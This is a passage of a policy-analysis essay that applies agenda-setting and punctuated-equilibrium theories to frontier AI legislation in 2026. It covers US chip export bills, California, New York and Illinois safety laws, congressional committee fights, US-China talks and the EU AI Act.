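Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, faced allegations of helping to get restricted chips to China. A Republican committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May.

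Members of both parties now wanted to show that they were doing something about chips and China, and the last big bill of the year was almost finished. They revised Banks's bill and others that had been around for months, and pressed to attach them. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the final approval that three of the bills needed, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what the three would do:

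- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop companies selling chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The draft that Lau and colleagues described in November would have made the ban permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would limit sales of the machines that make chips. Negotiators softened it, so foreign firms could still service some restricted machines in China if they got American permission.

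In that first week of December, the restrictions had reached the decision agenda and had very good prospects, but they had not been adopted because the defence bill had still not passed.

The scandal probably mattered, because negotiators kept these bills at the stage where they had dropped Banks's earlier one. But other things had changed too. The Republicans had just lost an election. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so the main bill mostly wrote his position into law. Nvidia had stopped selling its best permitted chips to China, so it had less to lose. Chip tracking also looked more feasible. An industry group that included Nvidia had called it untested and possibly unworkable, but that week Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use software that can track chips.

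The restrictions might also matter to people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. Wiblin thinks the restrictions would give the United States a stronger bargaining position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

### Does the framework explain anything in advance?

Kingdon's three streams theory doesn't explain the outcome in the Nvidia case, because it would also have fit the opposite outcome. If negotiators had taken Banks's bill out again, a follower of Kingdon could have said that the politics wasn't ready. The case is easy to describe in terms of three streams now, but in July it would have been much harder to say whether Banks would succeed.

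Critics also doubt that the streams are as separate as Kingdon thought. Gary Mucciaroni argued in 1992 that they often depend on one another, so that a change in one sets off a change in another. The Wilmington vote is a clear example, because the residents who disliked the data centres and collected the signatures also defined the problem, supplied the remedy and produced a measure of the public mood. Coxon chose when to resign and what to write. If advocates can create the events that open windows, then describing windows as simply opening leaves out the advocates' role.

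This second criticism is factually correct but proves less than it seems to. Advocates can issue warnings whenever they like but can't control the response. Congress ignored similar warnings from other researchers who had left AI companies. No reporting has connected the people campaigning for chip restrictions to the revelations about Huang. Schiff calls the streams "partially independent", which is easier to defend than Kingdon's claim but still leaves open why the same action works in one month and fails in another.

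Stating in advance what would count as a failure answers the first criticism. In the textbook *Theories of the Policy Process* (2018), Herweg, Nikolaos Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer derived hypotheses from the framework. Four of these hypotheses apply to AI, and events in the new Congress could contradict each one.

| Hypothesis | The record so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
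| A problem opens a window more easily if it threatens politicians' re-election | The Senate moved quickly on electricity costs and not on frontier AI | Congress passes strict rules on loss of control and ignores data centres |
| Proposals that fit the majority's ideology reach the agenda more easily | Republican leaders made no time for AI safety bills | A Democratic House gives them no more time than the Republicans did |
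| Adoption is likelier when fewer people can veto it | Biden acted alone in 2023, while no frontier AI bill has passed Congress | A strict AI law passes over Trump's opposition |
| Advocates with access and persistence succeed more often | Banks, a senator, came back after losing in 2025 | Newcomers with no access do just as well |

Some of these hypotheses are close to common sense. All of them are probabilistic, so any of them could fail in a single case. One strict AI law passed over a veto, for example, would not refute the third. Testing them properly requires evidence from many bills in several countries, including some where a majority can legislate without a president's consent.

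## Why some institutions act on AI risk before others

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all had. Officials in all these places could read the same forecasts and follow the same incidents, but their governments differed in which institutions had the power to act and who controlled them.

### Long stability and sudden change

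Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed punctuated equilibrium theory in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They took the name from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly.

According to Baumgartner and Jones, a small group of institutions often controls a policy issue, and a favourable description of the issue (its "policy image") helps keep outsiders away. During this time, officials make only small adjustments. If critics find a new description that catches on, other institutions can claim that the issue is their business. Their hearings and rulings attract more attention, which brings in still more institutions, and policy can change a great deal within a few years.

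Nuclear power was one of their main cases. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy ran the civilian programme almost by themselves, and most Americans expected it to provide cheap, clean electricity. Critics later persuaded many people that nuclear power endangered health and the environment, and courts, state regulators and other committees became involved. Congress voted to break up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, though rising costs and weaker demand for electricity also contributed.

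A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. Venue shopping means taking an issue to the venue that seems most likely to decide it in one's favor. Advocates who fail in Congress can try California's legislature, and companies that lose there can ask Congress to override the state. Companies can also hope that courts will rule against state laws. In late 2025 the White House created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

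Kingdon mainly wanted to know why governments take up an idea when they do. Baumgartner and Jones also wanted to explain why policy stays the same for so long, and they paid more attention to which institution is in charge. A follower of Kingdon would describe September 2026 as a policy window that opened and closed in Washington. Baumgartner and Jones would ask whether the alarm changed who had authority over AI, and what state governments and the EU were doing in the meantime.

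### From SB 1047 to SB 315

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its official sponsors, the outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it, included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the statement on extinction the year before. California was a sensible venue because it was home to most of the leading American AI companies, one party controlled the state government, and the state senate had no filibuster.

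The bill covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. Many AI companies and investors had opposed it, as had Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which Wiener had based partly on their advice.

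New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Demand | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
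|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hire outside auditors | Every year | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Don't release a model that is unreasonably dangerous | Yes | No | No |
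| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

After SB 1047 was vetoed, SB 53 kept the duties to disclose but dropped the duties that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. It also lowered the fines. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the largest fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, or about 26 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its late-2025 rate.

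Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain these changes well. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also excludes small models. He seems to have cared more about how much the law required of companies than about which models it covered.

Illinois then revived one of the lost demands with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual outside audits. The auditors check whether a company is following its own safety framework, as Transformer explains, while the federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan would also have auditors judge whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises to test every six months whether its model can help someone build a bioweapon, an Illinois auditor can check whether it ran the tests but doesn't have to decide whether six months is too long.

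These laws are more clearly connected to the forecasters' concerns than anything in Congress's record is, because an organization focused on the risk of AI catastrophe helped promote the first bill and later legislators reused parts of it. But no particular scenario can be credited with the laws. *AI 2027*, for example, came out more than a year after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### What divides state legislators

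In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how state politicians began to split along party lines over AI. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to all 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states replied. They also studied the debates over four AI measures that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado enacted between 2019 and 2022.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties differed more over how to regulate. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Republicans also gave much more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did.

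Jacobson and her co-authors identify four things that can set off a partisan fight:

- The problem: legislators agreed about secrecy more easily than about racial bias.
- The policy tool: a duty to tell people about AI divided them less than a duty to report data to the state.
- The participants: a contest between business groups and civil rights groups tends to split the parties, while academics can appeal to both.
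- The policy area: debates about AI in policing or insurance can inherit old disputes in those fields.

Idaho's case shows how a sponsor can avoid such a fight. In 2019 a Republican legislator wanted to regulate software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. When colleagues disputed that the software was racially biased, he dropped the requirement to prove it unbiased but kept the one to open it to inspection. The bill then passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped draft the bill.

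In Colorado, a 2021 bill on AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote, with ten insurance associations against it and twelve rights and consumer groups in favour. A stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican support the next year. It covered schools as well as the police, and six academics gave evidence for it. A sponsor could present such a bill to the same legislature as a policing measure or an education measure. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It concerns which policy area people think an issue belongs to, unlike venue shopping, which concerns which institution will decide the issue.

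The survey is weak evidence that the parties agreed. Only about 2 percent of legislators replied, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. With groups that small, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could easily be chance, so the researchers could have missed quite large disagreements. The case studies are more persuasive because they follow what legislators said and did, but they include only bills that passed.

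The findings fit some of what happened later with frontier AI. Disclosure was the easiest thing to agree on, and loss of control is a new problem that neither party has claimed as its own issue, which may help explain why Hawley and Blumenthal could work together. But Democrats controlled California's legislature and governorship in 2024, so a partisan split can't explain the veto of SB 1047. Opposition from AI companies and senior Democrats is a better explanation.

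The researchers also warned that agreement on light rules may hide a deeper disagreement, because one side sees them as a first step and the other as a way to prevent stricter ones. Illinois went from disclosure to audits within a year of California's law, which gives each side reason for its view.

More states may follow after the November election. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. Ted Lieu had already used the states as a bargaining point in January 2026, before the election. He asked the White House and the industry whether they wanted AI regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026).

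### Who should own AI in Congress

Several committees in Congress can claim jurisdiction over part of AI policy, and many members think a single committee should coordinate the work. In February 2025, Jay Obernolte was pushing for a House select committee. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were resisting because they felt he wanted to "steal their jurisdiction away". He denied this and said he didn't mind if bills went to two or three other committees, as long as there was a "nucleus" to launch them.

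The alarm of September 2026 revived the idea of a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders for one the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did the same two weeks later. Luján wrote that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and cited the July incidents as evidence that Congress needed to improve its oversight (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He promised that the new panel would "complement, not displace" existing committees, and warned against assuming that every prediction about AI would come true.

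In November Senator John Hickenlooper tried to get a commitment from the two candidates in the Democratic leadership election, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, by withholding his endorsement and sending his proposal to both. Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, also wanted a joint committee, arguing that the danger of automated AI research was urgent enough to justify one (Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

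Committee leaders have more to lose. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the committee on health and labour, didn't immediately endorse the idea either, even though he wants to ban superintelligence. Other incoming Democratic leaders were lobbying against a House panel, reportedly to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

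Jurisdiction gives committee chairs real power. They decide which bills reach a committee vote and usually control subpoenas, as The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains. Existing committees also have experienced staff, while a new committee would spend months hiring.

Who chairs a committee could matter a great deal for whether it takes up catastrophic risk. Zoe Lofgren, in line to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop that AI would be one of her legislative priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*). In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, partly because she thought it concentrated on existential risk and neglected harms such as misinformation and discrimination. She may have changed her mind since, but a committee can work on AI for two years and spend little of that time on loss of control.

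Some advocates have therefore focused on the existing committees. Two days after the election, more than 50 groups asked Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries not to let allies of big technology companies chair the committees that handle AI. The groups wanted chairs who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs, according to Bolden in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

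Congress had a similar argument over climate change in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said such committees were as useful as feathers on a fish. They agreed on a committee that could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. The select committee publicized the issue for four years, but the main climate bill went through Dingell's old committee and then died in the Senate.

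Jeffries already tried a version that threatened nobody when he set up a commission of House Democrats on AI in December 2025. He made the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees co-chairs by virtue of their positions (Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025)). It could study AI, but as a party body it couldn't issue subpoenas or approve bills. Hindustan Times points out that earlier working groups and new committees on AI produced little more than basic proposals and road maps.

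A committee with full authority over AI would be more useful, but it could favor the industry. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had such authority over nuclear power, and for years it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. Dividing authority over AI among many committees slows legislation, but the industry then can't protect itself by winning over just one of them.

In early December 2026 Congress had no AI committee, and it was not certain to create one. Jeffries had declined in October to rule one out. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over the candidate who had endorsed a joint committee, and Schumer hadn't said whether he supported one. The new Congress can take up the question when it meets on 3 January.

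### The White House and Beijing

Presidents can act much faster than Congress, but they still have to settle disputes among their own officials. In 2026 Trump withdrew an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models at the last minute. David Sacks had led the attempts to stop it, but Trump's chief of staff, treasury secretary and national cyber director revived it, and Trump signed it about a week later. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, thought the order was a mistake because it prepared the way for a licensing system.

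The White House accord of 29 September was also voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to set up internal controls, give a board committee responsibility for safety and hire an outside auditor. Illinois requires outside audits by law, while California and New York dropped them from their laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the president to whom the companies made their promise leaves office in January 2029.

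Four days before the accord, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned to hold another exchange by November.

Only talks between the US and Chinese governments could directly address the objection that China won't stop. Vance, Johnson and Trump all raised some form of it, and no state legislature can do anything about it. But talks can't bind anyone until they produce an agreement. Biden and Xi's governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was sensible, but it didn't require either country to slow AI development, and *AI 2040: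 Plan A* depends on a far more demanding agreement.

### Europe's rules and a forecast in a budget speech

The EU acted early largely because it was already writing a law when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law. The draft covered uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and had no special rules for general-purpose models.

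In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add rules for general-purpose models to the draft AI Act. That November, France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising model developers of their own, argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise reached in December put extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

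These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but not enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models.

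In September 2023, while the law was still under negotiation, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction in her annual address to the Parliament. That shows she had noticed the statement, but the Parliament had voted for its own rules on these models three months earlier.

In May 2025, speaking about the EU's next long-term budget, von der Leyen said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. She said that when the current budget was negotiated, people had expected this only around 2050. When researchers asked the Commission for evidence, it cited sources including statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. That November, a group of scientists asked her to retract the claim because they considered such statements marketing by people who profit from excitement about AI.

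The scientists had a good point about the evidence. Chief executives know things that outsiders don't, but they also have products to sell, and the Commission could have relied on forecasters with less to gain. It is harder to say whether the forecast itself was wrong, because "approach human reasoning" is so vague that people could look at the AI of late 2026 and reach either conclusion.

Von der Leyen used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget, not for stricter rules. Six months later the Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act.

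### Whether venues come to agree

In a 2023 study of Germany, political scientists Nicole Lemke, Philipp Trein and Frédéric Varone examined how ideas about AI differ between venues. They expected people in a new policy area to focus on different problems and solutions at first, then settle on the same ones as the area matures. The study covered the year before and the year after Germany adopted its national AI strategy in November 2018.

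The researchers collected 281 newspaper articles, 356 contributions to parliamentary debates and 818 comments from a government consultation. They coded 1,035 statements from these sources by the problem each speaker raised, such as education or health, and the kind of solution, such as regulation or public investment. They then measured how central each problem and solution was to the debate in each place.

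People largely agreed on the problems, and technology, business and education were important in all three settings. They agreed much less on solutions. Members of parliament mostly talked about investment and about information and education, while the newspapers gave more space to regulation and to voluntary action by companies. In the second year, regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the newspapers, so the two debates became somewhat more similar.

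The researchers call the evidence of convergence tentative, and two years is a short time to watch a policy area mature. One person coded each text and another checked it, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often two people coding independently would agree. Newspapers can't make binding decisions, so only part of the comparison concerns venues in the strict sense.

American frontier AI law shows the same tendency more clearly. California and New York require much the same published safety plans, and the federal draft of June 2026 used California's definition of a catastrophic risk. By the test in the German study, this policy area seems to be maturing, at least among the people who write bills. Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress hadn't joined the consensus by December.

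### A punctuation or steady accumulation

Baumgartner and Jones later tested their theory on government budgets. If yearly changes followed a normal distribution, a change more than four standard deviations from the average would occur about once in 16,000 cases. In real budgets, changes that large are far more common, and so are years with almost no change. There are too few frontier AI laws to run the same test on them.

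Attention to AI risk has come in bursts, in the spring of 2023 and again in September 2026, but state laws seem to have accumulated steadily. SB 1047 would have been a large jump, but it failed. California then adopted its mildest parts, New York copied most of them, and Illinois added audits. None of these steps followed a disaster, and Illinois had passed its bill before the attack on Hugging Face. Governments can also undo earlier steps, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order.

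AI also fits the theory awkwardly because no established group of institutions was in charge of frontier models. Companies decided what to build and when to release it. If that counts as the old arrangement, a punctuation would mean governments taking over some of those decisions. The laws in California, New York and Illinois and the White House accord all leave those decisions with the companies.

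The EU has gone further than American governments. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict a general-purpose model or take it off the market, and to fine a company that refuses. European legislators added these rules to a bill that was already moving, and took about three years to get from the first proposal to a law. If the Commission ever forces a leading company to withdraw a model, that would much more plausibly count as a punctuation (a sudden, large change in policy) than anything American governments had done by the end of 2026.
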